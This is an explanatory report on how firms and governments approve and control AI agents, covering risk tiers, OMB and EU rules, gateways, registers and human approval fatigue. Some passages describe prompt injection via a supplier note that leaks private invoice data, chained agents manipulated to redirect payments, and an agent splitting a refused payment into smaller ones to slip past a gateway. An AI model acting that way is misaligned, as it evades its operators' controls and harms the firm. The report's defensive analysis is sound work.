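The firm also has to know how many unapproved tools it has. If it has found only 50 of the 200, it will divide 4 incidents by 50 tools and get a rate of 8 per 100. If it knew about all 200 tools but still only 4 incidents, it would get 2 per 100. The true rate is 5 per 100. Missing incidents make the calculated rate too low and missing tools make it too high, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel out.

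Unapproved tools are hard to find even when a firm searches for them. In Canale and Soulis's test of their detection software, about one scan in three caught an agent that ran only intermittently. Many firms don't search regularly. In IBM's 2025 study, 34% of the organizations with AI governance policies regularly audited for unapproved AI, and those that did made up about 13% of the whole sample.

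People often report incidents that software misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. People have less reason to report a problem with an unapproved tool, because they would have to admit using it. IBM found that organizations' own security teams detected 57% of breaches involving shadow AI, compared with 50% of all breaches. That higher share doesn't rule out underreporting, because it covers only breaches that somebody found and the organization recognized as involving shadow AI.

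In the example, approved tools also cause larger losses per tool. This is a poor reason to abolish approval, because approved tools often have access to more valuable systems. Suppose 200 of the approved tools, and none of the unapproved ones, can release payments. Those 200 cause 15 incidents, with an average loss of $260,000, while the other 800 approved tools cause 5 incidents, with an average loss of $20,000.

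Among tools that can't release payments, the approved ones cause 0.6 incidents per 100 tools and the unapproved ones cause 5. The loss per tool is $125 for approved tools and $1,500 for unapproved ones. Approved tools now look much safer, although the firm's total losses haven't changed. The firm can't make the same comparison for tools that can release payments, because all of them went through approval.

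*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) tries to measure incidents against the overall use of AI with several sets of records, and warns that each has its own bias. Growing public interest in AI leads to more reports even if the tools become no more dangerous, while routine failures may attract less coverage as people get used to them. Even a perfect measure of total AI use wouldn't separate approved from unapproved tools.

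### Data that would settle it

For each incident, a firm would need to record whether anyone had approved the tool and, if so, who did, for what purpose and with which permissions. It should also record whether the tool stayed within that approval and who discovered the problem. These fields would distinguish Samsung's case, in which employees entered forbidden data into a permitted tool, from the Australian one. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases contain only what people publish or volunteer, and that some governments are beginning to require reports. Regulators that already collect reports could add a question about approval with little extra work.

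A firm could estimate how many unapproved tools it has with a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose a search of network traffic finds 60 unapproved agents, and a separate search of company computers finds 50, including 30 that the first search also found. The second search therefore found half of the first group. If it also found about half of all unapproved agents, there are about 100 in total. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to miss the same agents, such as those on employees' personal laptops.

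The firm would also have to count near misses. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) separates the chance that a system fails from the chance that a failure leads to harm. If an agent misreads one invoice in 100 and a clerk catches nine in ten of these errors, only one invoice in 1,000 leads to a bad payment. An incident record includes only the bad payments, so a low rate could be due to an accurate agent or a careful clerk. The paper recommends getting audit data directly from organizations that use AI. Voluntary reports wouldn't be enough. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA, which runs a voluntary reporting system for aviation, says its reports can't be used to measure how often problems happen.

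One firm would probably have too few incidents to tell whether approved and unapproved tools have different incident rates. If 2% of approved tools and 4% of unapproved tools cause an incident each year, a study would need about 1,140 tools of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a year. Several large firms would have to combine their records, using the same definitions of a tool and an incident.

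Even then, the teams that ask for approval may be more careful in other ways. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* suggests calculating how strong such a hidden difference would have to be to explain the whole gap. If unapproved tools have R times the risk of approved ones, carelessness would have to multiply both the chance of skipping approval and the chance of an incident by at least R + √(R(R − 1)), which is about 3.4 for a doubled risk. Carelessness could plausibly have that large an effect, so a firm would get better evidence from a randomized trial across departments, like the one suggested earlier for reducing bypass.

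Central and distributed approval both produce approved tools, so a firm comparing them should also count the incidents from tools that bypassed each process. Otherwise a strict board could look safer than it is, as in the earlier example of bypass.

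## Dividing approval by risk

Federated approval is meant to give dangerous agents a strict review without delaying harmless ones. Sorting the agents by risk is the hard part, because it has to happen before anyone has examined them closely.

### From a form to an approver

The team that wants an agent first fills in a short form. A fixed rule then turns the answers into a risk tier, which determines who must approve the agent. The questions should be about checkable facts, because a team asked whether its agent is "high-risk" will be tempted to choose the answer that gets the quickest review. For example, the payment system's settings show whether an agent can release a payment by itself.

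The table gives one possible scheme for a large manufacturer. It scores an agent from 1 to 3 on five factors.

| Factor | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach of data | Reads ordinary business records | Reads confidential records or changes one team's | Changes records that other teams rely on, or reads medical files |
| Reversibility | Staff can undo a mistake in minutes | Staff can usually undo it, with effort | Staff often can't undo it |
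| Money at stake before anyone would notice | Under $5,000 | $5,000 to $100,000 | Over $100,000 |
| Effects on outsiders | None | Inconvenience or a small loss | Injury, a large loss or a loss of legal rights |
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone within fixed limits | Acts alone with few limits |

An agent's tier is its highest score on any factor. The team's manager approves Tier 1 agents. Tier 2 agents also need approval from the department that would bear most of the loss, which for payments might be the treasury. The central board decides on Tier 3 agents after hearing from the manager and that department.

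### Three accounts-payable agents

Suppose the finance department proposes three versions of its accounts-payable agent. The first drafts payments for a clerk to release. The second pays invoices of up to $500 by itself, with a limit of $5,000 a day. The third changes a supplier's bank details when the supplier writes to say it has a new account.

| Factor | Drafts payments | Pays up to $500 | Changes bank details |
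|---|---|---|---|
| Reach of data | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Money at stake | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Effects on outsiders | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Autonomy | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Tier** | **1** | **2** | **3** |

The drafting agent belongs in Tier 1 only if the clerk really reads the drafts.

For the second agent, the daily ceiling matters more than the limit on each invoice. If the finance department checks the agent's payments once a week, the agent could lose $25,000 over five working days before anyone noticed. Without the ceiling, an agent that handles 10,000 invoices a month could pay out up to $5 million a month in amounts that each look trivial, and would therefore belong in Tier 3.

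The third agent never pays anyone, so the team might give it a 1 for money at stake. The team might also give it a 1 for reversibility, because staff can retype the old account number, and a 1 for effects on outsiders. But if a criminal sent the request, every later payment to that supplier would go to the criminal. The team's scores for this agent add up to 8, compared with 10 for the agent that pays small invoices, so adding the scores would rank the more dangerous agent as safer. Using the highest score would still put the third agent in Tier 3, because other departments rely on the supplier file.

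Using the highest score has the disadvantage of sending the board more cases. If 10% of agents scored 3 on each factor, and the factors were independent, 41% of agents would be in Tier 3. If the same 10% scored 3 on every factor, only they would be in Tier 3. A firm could apply its rule to last year's proposals to find out how many the board would have received.

Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, propose a similar order for small and medium-sized companies. They say that checking invoices against orders and delivery records is a good task for an agent if a person approves the result. They would let the agent handle standard cases alone only after its results had been stable, and they advise against starting with autonomous high-value payments. They acknowledge that their framework still needs testing in real companies.

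### Schemes from AWS and Singapore

AWS sorts agents into four tiers, from most to least dangerous. Tier 1 covers agents that affect safety or deal with customers, Tier 2 those that cross business units or use shared data, Tier 3 those that stay inside one unit, and Tier 4 personal assistants that can't change shared systems. The tiers depend on how far a failure could spread. AWS says autonomy also matters, so a highly autonomous agent inside one unit may need more oversight than a less autonomous one that works across several. But it gives no scale for autonomy, and two reviewers could easily disagree about how autonomous an agent is. The agent that pays small invoices works entirely inside the finance department, which suggests Tier 3, yet under AWS's separate test for council review it would go to the council because a mistake could affect a supplier.

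Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and revised it in May after hearing from more than 60 companies. The framework is voluntary, though Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework separates factors that make a failure worse, such as access to sensitive data and irreversible actions, from factors that make one more likely, such as autonomy, complex tasks and exposure to untrusted outside data. All three accounts-payable agents read invoices from outside, so a criminal could try to deceive any of them.

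IMDA doesn't prescribe tiers or say who should approve each one, but some of the companies it describes have decided both for themselves. Dayos, an automation company, scored every type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

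Dayos therefore sorts individual actions into tiers, whereas AWS sorts whole agents. Under the Dayos approach, the finance department could have a single agent that may draft any payment and release payments under $500, but may not edit bank details. The department would need the board's approval only to let the agent edit bank details.

The pharmaceutical company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, is closer to the usual idea of federated approval. It sorts agents into five levels of agency based on factors such as their permissions and the amount of human oversight. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, those in the middle need an AI impact assessment, and those at the higher levels go to the company's architecture reviewers and sometimes need testing. By default, MSD also confines agents that come with a supplier's software to that supplier's system. IMDA gives no approval times,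 refusal rates or incident counts for either company, so these are examples of workable designs, but not evidence that the designs reduce harm.

### Boards and waivers in the US government

The largest public example of federated approval is in the US government. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires the larger agencies to have an AI governance board. The agency's deputy head chairs the board, with the chief AI officer as vice-chair. The board coordinates policy but doesn't have to approve each use of AI. OMB wants trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to accept the risk, preferably those responsible for the results of the program that uses the AI.

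The memorandum has essentially two tiers. A use is "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes this for listed purposes, including medical diagnosis, hiring and decisions on loans or benefits. An official who thinks the presumption is wrong in a particular case must notify the chief AI officer in writing, who can overrule the official at any time.

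Before a high-impact use begins, the agency has to test the AI and assess its likely effects. An agency reviewer who did not help develop the AI comments on the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. The agency must also monitor the AI, train its operators and, where appropriate, give affected people a way to appeal. It has to stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply.

The chief AI officer can make an exception for a pilot of limited size and length, and can waive a requirement for a specific system if meeting it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Only the chief AI officer may grant a waiver, and must report it to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. Some agencies are stricter. According to the National Law Review, the National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances".

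These rules still appear to be in force in December 2026. At the end of September, FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported that the inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA) had told the agency it needed an AI governance board and better classification of high-impact uses.

### What agencies' inventories show

Agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, not counting the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. They labeled 12% of these uses high-impact. Government Executive (2026) counts 445 high-impact uses, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Agencies decided that another 110 uses were not high-impact even though OMB presumed they were, about one for every four labeled high-impact.

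Many agencies justified these choices by saying that the AI wasn't the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analyzed the inventory at the Brookings Institution, called that definition extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said it would be easier to determine whether AI was part of the decision process at all. Her test would close a loophole, but it would also cover many minor uses, such as a tool that sorts an applicant's documents.

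Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to bring their high-impact uses into compliance or stop them. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* covers 28 agencies. Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses in operation and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. NASA said its only high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed nobody had completed the independent review. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had posted no update and didn't respond to questions.

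The Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified some AI uses from high-impact to not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. Energy's changes covered two general-purpose Microsoft tools at a national laboratory, and the new label may well be right. But an agency facing a deadline has a reason to downgrade its AI uses, and the inventories contain too little detail for an outsider to judge whether the changes were justified.

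Agencies almost never used waivers. One of the few exempted a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, even though the Energy Department didn't classify the tool as high-impact. Agencies may have had little need for waivers because they could change a system's risk label instead, which removes all the requirements at once and needs no annual recertification.

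A central body can also lower the tier of a whole class of uses. OMB presumes that AI for screening job applicants is high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (August 2026) reported that OPM, the government's personnel office, had told agencies that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants probably wasn't high-impact. An agency that followed this advice might avoid pointless work, or it might stop testing a tool that in practice determines who gets an interview.

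### European duties for organizations that use high-risk AI

The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for organizations that use high-risk AI ("deployers") as well as the companies that supply it. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include hiring, managing workers, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits.

A deployer must follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Any input data it controls must be relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system appears dangerous, the deployer must suspend it and notify the supplier and the authorities. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them. Public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, must first assess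 the effects on people's fundamental rights.

These duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the uses in Annex III, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. As of December 2026, a company therefore has about a year to find out which of its agents are high-risk.

The "principal basis" problem also arises under the Act. An AI system for a listed purpose can be exempt from the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the decision. This exception doesn't cover systems that profile individuals. A company that repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use can also take on the supplier's much heavier duties. A team could bring those duties on the company by reusing a document-sorting agent to rank job applicants, even without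 changing any code.

The European and American lists mainly concern people's rights and safety, so neither would usually cover the accounts-payable agent, even the version that changes bank details. If a company sent only legally high-risk agents to its board, the finance department alone could approve the company's most dangerous agent.

### AI developers' limits on their own use

Companies that develop AI often use new models internally before releasing them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered important agents used only inside the company if they substantially advanced what AI could do. An internal safety group reviewed the evidence and made recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership made the decision.

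Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, the work of making AI more powerful. The wait is an experiment, and it resembles an approval tier for one especially risky use.

A fixed wait is easy to verify and hard for an impatient team to argue with. But a two-week wait helps only if people test the model during that time and somebody has the authority to extend the wait if they find a fault. There are no published results yet. Developers also have the finance team's problem on a larger scale, because they get much of the benefit of using a model early while other people could bear much of the harm.

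### Teams that understate the risk

If a lower tier means a faster answer, some teams will describe their agents as safer than they are. The usual remedy is to audit a random sample of the agents that got a light review. A reviewer at Dayos does something similar every two weeks, examining a selection of the requests its agent handled alone.

Suppose a firm has 600 agents in Tier 1, audits 60 and finds that 3 belong in a higher tier. The best estimate is that 30 of the 600, or 5%, are in the wrong tier. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%, but the firm still knows much more than it did before the audit.

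Random audits are a weaker deterrent. If a false answer saves a team six weeks of waiting and the firm audits 10% of agents, it would have to suspend each misclassified agent it caught for more than 60 weeks to make false answers lose teams time on average. If it audited half of them, the suspension would have to be more than 12 weeks. The firm could get by with fewer audits if it concentrated on suspicious cases. With a threshold of $5,000, for example, an auditor might start with the agents whose teams reported $4,900 at stake.

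Publishing the decisions also helps. OMB requires agencies to release summaries of their waivers and of any decision that a use presumed to be high-impact is not. Reporters noticed the changed labels because the inventories were public. A company could let all its employees see each agent's tier and the answers used to assign it. The treasury team might then notice that finance had described an agent with access to bank details as harmless.

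There is little evidence on how well any of this works. IMDA doesn't report how many errors Dayos's audits have found. The SBA had identified no high-impact uses by April, although lending is central to its work and OMB presumes that AI for loan decisions is high-impact. The inspector general criticized the SBA's classification five months later. An outside audit can evidently expose such a problem, but it isn't yet clear whether the agency will correct it.

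### Low-risk agents that are dangerous together

Suppose one agent updates suppliers' contact details from incoming emails, a second checks any change of bank account by writing to the contact on file, and a third pays invoices. A criminal who gets the first agent to record a false email address will receive the second agent's request for confirmation and can approve a false bank account. Each agent might look fairly safe on its own approval form, but together they can send the supplier's payments to the criminal.

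Amounts add up too. Twenty agents that can each pay $5,000 a day can pay $100,000 a day between them.

IMDA recommends using several agents with narrow permissions instead of one that can do everything, which is generally good security practice. But a team can also cite this advice to justify splitting a Tier 3 agent into three Tier 1 agents. IMDA also recommends testing agents together, because some failures appear only when they interact. In one of its examples, a customer service agent grants refunds to settle complaints while another agent blocks them to protect revenue.

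A firm could require the owner of each shared system to approve any new agent that can change it. The owner of the supplier file would then see that one agent edits contacts and another relies on them. The firm could also cap the combined daily payments of all its agents and, once they reach the cap, send the next proposal to the board. Both remedies are plausible, but no published study appears to have measured whether they prevent losses.

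### Tiers that go out of date

An agent may need to move to a different tier after it is approved. The finance department might raise the $500 limit to $2,000, or a supplier might replace the language model. AWS says an agent that gains access to data outside its business unit should move up a tier. IMDA suggests that organizations define triggers for a new review, including a new model or tool, a different business setting, worse performance and a change in the law. A small change to a prompt might need only a light review, while a new model might need a full one. A change that affects high-stakes decisions might require an immediate reassessment of the risk.

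Triggers work only if somebody notices the change, so it makes sense to give approvals an expiry date too. If approvals last a year, an unnoticed change at a random time would go unreviewed for six months on average.

The federal deadline of April 2026 is the best available evidence on time limits. Around that date, agencies retired some uses, paused others and added details to their inventories, which suggests that a deadline can make people review AI they already use. The deadline also coincided with the changed labels and the missing updates. A firm that sets expiry dates should therefore have someone outside the team check any agent that moves to a lower tier shortly before its approval expires.

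### Boards that keep too many cases

A board may keep control of routine cases because its members expect blame if a team makes a mistake. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* lists a risk-averse culture as one of several factors that slow adoption. Risk tiers alone don't solve this. The financial company FinCo had them, and its low-risk proposals still moved no faster than the rest.

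One remedy is a time limit on decisions, after which a late case passes to a named deputy who has to decide it. Automatic approval after ten days would be dangerous for Tier 3 agents, because a board that received 12 cases a week and could decide only 10 would eventually let one in six through without a decision.

A team should also be able to appeal its tier to someone outside the board. The federal rules allow something close to this, since an official can rebut the presumption that a use is high-impact. The 110 cases show that officials use this right, but not how many of their decisions were correct. If nearly all appeals succeed, either the rule puts too many agents in the high tier or the people hearing the appeals are too lenient. An audit of the successful appeals would help show which.

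The board can use its record of past decisions to judge when teams could approve a type of agent themselves. If it has approved 30 similar agents in a row without requiring a change, the share of such agents that need a change is probably below 10%. That may be low enough to let teams approve agents that draft payments, but not agents that change bank details. The record is useful only if the board really examined the 30 agents.

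A central body can also release control in stages. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, began in October 2025 by giving AI coding agents only to its own employees, for low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. By mid-2026 it was starting to extend access to developers in other agencies, with contractors to follow. By then it also let users run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, where the agent could carry out some commands without asking a person for approval each time.

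## Registers, runtime controls and renewed approval

A runtime control is a limit that software enforces while an agent runs, such as a spending cap or a blocked tool. With these controls, a central body can enforce its rules without having to approve every agent itself. For example, the finance department could approve its own accounts-payable agent, and the company's payment rules would still apply to every invoice.

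### One payment, step by step

The version of the agent that may pay invoices of up to $500, and no more than $5,000 a day, has its own account, separate from any employee's. This lets the company tell which actions were the agent's and switch the account off. The agent's entry in the agent register lists its owner, purpose, tools, limits and the date its approval expires.

After the agent matches a $480 invoice to an order, it asks to use the tool that releases payments. The request first goes to a gateway, a program between agents and the company's systems. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026), a design from an agent software company, describes a request by its principal, action, resource and context. Here the principal is the agent's account, the action is a payment, the resource is the payment system, and the context includes facts such as the amount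 and the day's total so far.

The gateway then applies the company's rules in the order that *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends. Rules that forbid an action come first, then rules that allow one, and a person decides any request that no rule covers. If the agent has already paid out $4,300 that day, its next three requests might go as follows.

| Request | What the rules say | Result |
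|---|---|---|
| Pay $480 | Within both limits | Allowed |
| Pay $300 | Would bring the day's total to $5,080 | A clerk decides |
| Change a supplier's bank account | Forbidden to this agent | Refused |

The gateway logs each request, the rule it applied and the result. The log records what the agent did but little about why, as a network company executive points out in TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*.

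This gateway uses fixed rules instead of a language model, so a cleverly worded invoice can't make it raise a limit. But it checks only what its rules cover, and a forged $480 invoice that matched a real order would get through. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), agents are also designed to look for another route after a refusal. An agent that is refused permission to pay a $1,400 invoice could try three payments of less than $500. The gateway can prevent this if someone has written a rule that adds up the payments against each invoice.

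### An identity system and a list of approved tools

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID extends the system that many companies use for employees' accounts to cover AI agents. Each agent identity needs at least one sponsor, a person who is accountable for the agent's purpose and decides whether to keep the agent. Microsoft separates this role from that of the owner, who handles the technical setup.

An agent needs an access token, a temporary digital pass, to use a protected system. Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities* explains that Entra checks the company's policies before issuing a token. The company could tag the accounts-payable agent "Finance_Approved", tag the payment system "Finance", and block every agent whose tag doesn't match. Microsoft warns that Entra allows every agent's token request by default, so the company has to set up a policy that blocks unapproved agents itself.

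Entra usually rechecks access only when a token expires or something serious happens. It can therefore determine whether the agent may reach the payment system, but not whether a particular payment should be $480 or $48,000. The company needs a gateway, or limits inside the payment system, to control the amount. If the agent works on behalf of a signed-in employee, Entra issues the token to the employee and applies the employee's policies, which is a good reason to give an agent that moves money its own identity.

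The social media company Pinterest keeps a register of tool servers, programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Except for one-off experiments, every server must have an owning team, appear in the register and pass a security review and a legal and privacy review before production use. Some also need an AI review. sysdesign-wiki's *Building an MCP Ecosystem at Pinterest* (2026), which quotes the company's engineers, adds that the reviews determine which groups of employees can access each server. Agents' software can use the register to look up a server and check the user's permission, according to ByteByteGo's *How Pinterest Built a Production MCP Ecosystem*.

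| | Entra Agent ID | Pinterest's register |
|---|---|---|
| What it lists | Agents | Tool servers |
| Who answers for an entry | A sponsor | The owning team |
| What the center can approve | An agent's access to a system | A server, and who may use it |
| What it leaves out | Systems that don't rely on Entra | One-off experiments |

Pinterest's approach spares a central board from reviewing every agent, because one review of a server covers all the agents that use it. The company reported figures on usage and time saved, none of which measure safety. It counted 66,000 tool calls a month from 844 users. It dated the figures January 2025, probably a slip for 2026, since MCP was only two months old in January 2025. It also estimated that the tools saved 7,000 hours a month, or about six minutes per call, but this was based on estimates from the servers' owners, who had reason to estimate high.

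Such a register differs from the public MCP Registry. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) explains that the public registry verifies who published a server but stores only descriptions of servers, not their code. Microsoft (2026) advises companies to keep their own list of approved publishers and servers, and to turn on only the tools an agent needs.

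### Steps that are harmless apart

According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group, Amazon's central register sorts tool servers by what one Amazon engineer called the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An agent with all three could read a hostile message and send company secrets to whoever wrote it. Rules that apply to one tool at a time can't account for this combination.

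Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose writing rules about an agent's whole sequence of actions, which they call its path. They define a policy as a function:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

- A is the agent, including its registered owner, purpose and tools.
- P is the path so far, meaning every step the agent has completed in this task, with its inputs and outputs.
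- s\* is the step the agent proposes to take next.
- Σ is information shared across all the company's agents, such as which of them have read confidential files.

The result is the probability that taking step s\* would violate the policy. The function must return the same result for the same inputs so that an auditor can reproduce a decision.

One of their policies limits leaks by scoring each step that would send data outside the company. The score is the sensitivity rating of the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far, divided by the highest possible rating. Say invoices rate 1 out of 5 and suppliers' bank details rate 4. If the accounts-payable agent has read only invoices and wants to email a supplier, the score is 0.2, and the gateway might let the email go. If it has also read the bank details, the score is 0.8, and the gateway might stop the email or ask a clerk. Ordinary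 access control would treat both emails alike, because the agent is allowed to read the bank details and to send email.

To combine several policies, Kaptein and colleagues calculate the chance that a step violates at least one of them:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

Scores of 0.2 and 0.1 combine to 0.28. Twenty policies that each score 0.05 combine to 0.64, so a company with many policies could block a step that no single policy would block. The formula also treats violations of different policies as independent, although a step that violates one policy about confidential data would often violate another.

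The company aims to get as much useful work as possible from its agents while keeping expected violations below a set limit. Blocking everything would keep violations below the limit, but the agents would get no work done.

Kaptein and colleagues describe their paper as conceptual and report no experiments. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, whose product is the paper's example of an implementation. The product uses the scores as severity ratings because nobody has yet checked them against actual violations, so a score of 0.64 doesn't mean a 64% chance of a violation.

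The central idea has some experimental support. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested a gate that tracks which data went into which file in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, and only the history shows that the report contains what the user wanted to keep private.

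One agent carried out a forbidden action in 52 of 120 attacks without the gate and in 6 with it. The gate also reduced the legitimate tasks the agent completed from 104 to 100 of 120. A second agent had similar results. When Hossain and colleagues removed the gate's record of earlier steps, the share of multi-step violations it detected fell from 86% to 20%.

However, the agents used small language models, and the researchers wrote the attacks themselves. The gate also had complete records of what the agents did. When some records were missing, it blocked so many doubtful steps that only 77% of legitimate tasks succeeded. A company whose agents work across dozens of older systems would probably have gaps in its records.

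### When people stop reading

A gateway that sends difficult cases to a person depends on that person's attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on people who approve a coding agent's commands. The company hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

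Anthropic's automated reviewer, an AI model, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was promoting that reviewer, and the testers had less to lose than a clerk handling the company's money, because they weren't working on their own projects. Still, the effect is so large that it would be unwise to count an approval click as a safeguard without testing it.

Anthropic's usage data suggest that people pay more attention to larger decisions. Users approved 97% of individual requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work. Many of the rejected plans may have been poor rather than dangerous, and most individual requests were probably safe. Still, a clerk might learn more from one summary of the day's payment run than from 400 pop-ups.

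The information in an approval request also affects what people approve. In another part of their study, Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's actions. With an ordinary prompt, the volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe actions. When they also saw the exact action, the user's original instructions and a full log, they approved 32.5%. Organizing the same facts around the likely consequence reduced this to 24.2%, although this further drop could be due to chance. Half of the requests were unsafe, and people who see one unsafe request in a thousand would probably be less alert.

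Some people turn approval requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Weak review by users contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking. Because the sample included only reports of problems, it doesn't show how often turning off the requests leads to harm.

Rules written in advance could reduce the number of requests, but only if they decide cases instead of referring them to a person. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared several ways for people without a software background to supervise an agent during a simulated day. People who approved each action blocked about 60% of the actions that went beyond their instructions, while those who first wrote standing rules blocked about 40%. The rule-writers had chosen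 "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved most of the agent's requests, including 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in their group. A central body that writes "send to a human" into every rule would have much the same problem.

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found that commercial agents often make users choose between constant permission requests and an automated reviewer they can hardly control. Another option is to confine the agent to an isolated part of the computer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that this cut requests by 84%, but confinement works only if someone has set the boundaries correctly.

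If the accounts-payable agent handles 10,000 invoices a month and the gateway sends 5% of them to a clerk, the clerk has about 24 to check each working day instead of 476. The company could also copy Anthropic's method and occasionally insert a fake payment with the wrong bank account, set up so that no money moves if a clerk approves it. This would show what share of bad payments its clerks catch.

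### Why an approval runs out

An approval covers a particular agent doing a particular job, and either can change. Kaptein and colleagues suggest storing a digital fingerprint of the agent's definition when the company registers it. At the start of each task, the gateway compares the current definition's fingerprint with the stored one and stops the agent if somebody has edited its instructions or added a tool. But the fingerprint covers only the definition's contents. If the definition specifies "the latest version" of a language model, the supplier can replace the model without changing the fingerprint.

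Outside maintainers can also change the tools an agent uses. An agent learns how to use a tool by reading its description, and Microsoft (2026) warns that the agent can't tell whether an instruction there came from the agent's owner or the tool's maintainer. According to the consultancy SoftwareSeni, Microsoft's system compares each tool's description with the approved version when an agent connects, and pauses for the owner's review if the tool's abilities have changed.

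Different changes call for different reviewers. One reasonable division for the accounts-payable agent would be:

| Change | How the company could notice | Who should review it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The register records an exact version, and the supplier must announce changes | The finance team repeats its tests; the board sees the results if the agent is in the top risk tier |
| Tool | The gateway compares the tool with the approved version | The security department and the owner of the system the tool can change |
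| Data | The agent needs new access | The department that owns the data |
| Permission, such as a higher payment limit | Only the gateway's administrators can change it | The treasury, which would bear most of the loss |
| Purpose | Software may not notice | Whoever approved the original purpose |

A change of purpose is the hardest change to detect because the agent may need no new access. The finance department could start using its invoice records to decide which suppliers to drop, without changing the agent's model, tools or data. A small supplier could lose its business because of an unfair ranking that broke no payment rule.

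An expiry date gives reviewers a chance to catch what Kaptein and colleagues call drift, a gradual shift in behavior in which no single step looks alarming. Entra lets a company grant access for a limited time. Microsoft says the sponsor gets a warning as the end date approaches and can request an extension, which can trigger a new approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses its access. This is safer than letting a forgotten agent keep running, but could be awkward if the agent stops at the end of a busy month.

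When a sponsor leaves the company, Entra passes the role to the sponsor's manager. This keeps someone responsible for the agent, but the manager may never have heard of it. It would make sense to treat a new sponsor as another reason for a review.

Renewals can overload a board. With 1,200 agents and approvals that last a year, 100 come up for renewal each month, in addition to the 86 whose language model changes. If the board handles only the riskiest 5% of these cases, it has about nine a month, and the teams and system owners handle the rest.

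### What the register and the gateway miss

A register lists only the agents that somebody reported or a search found, and Canale and Soulis's tests showed that searches find only some of the agents running. A register is most reliable when an agent can't work without an entry. If the payment system blocks any agent without one, the company can know which agents have their own access to payments without finding every agent on every laptop. It can also compare the payment system's log with the register each month and investigate any account that appears only in the log.

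The company's controls also apply only to its own systems. Reid and colleagues point out that when agents from different organizations interact, no single organization can control the whole system. The gateway can limit what the accounts-payable agent sends to a supplier's agent, but not what the supplier's agent does with it.

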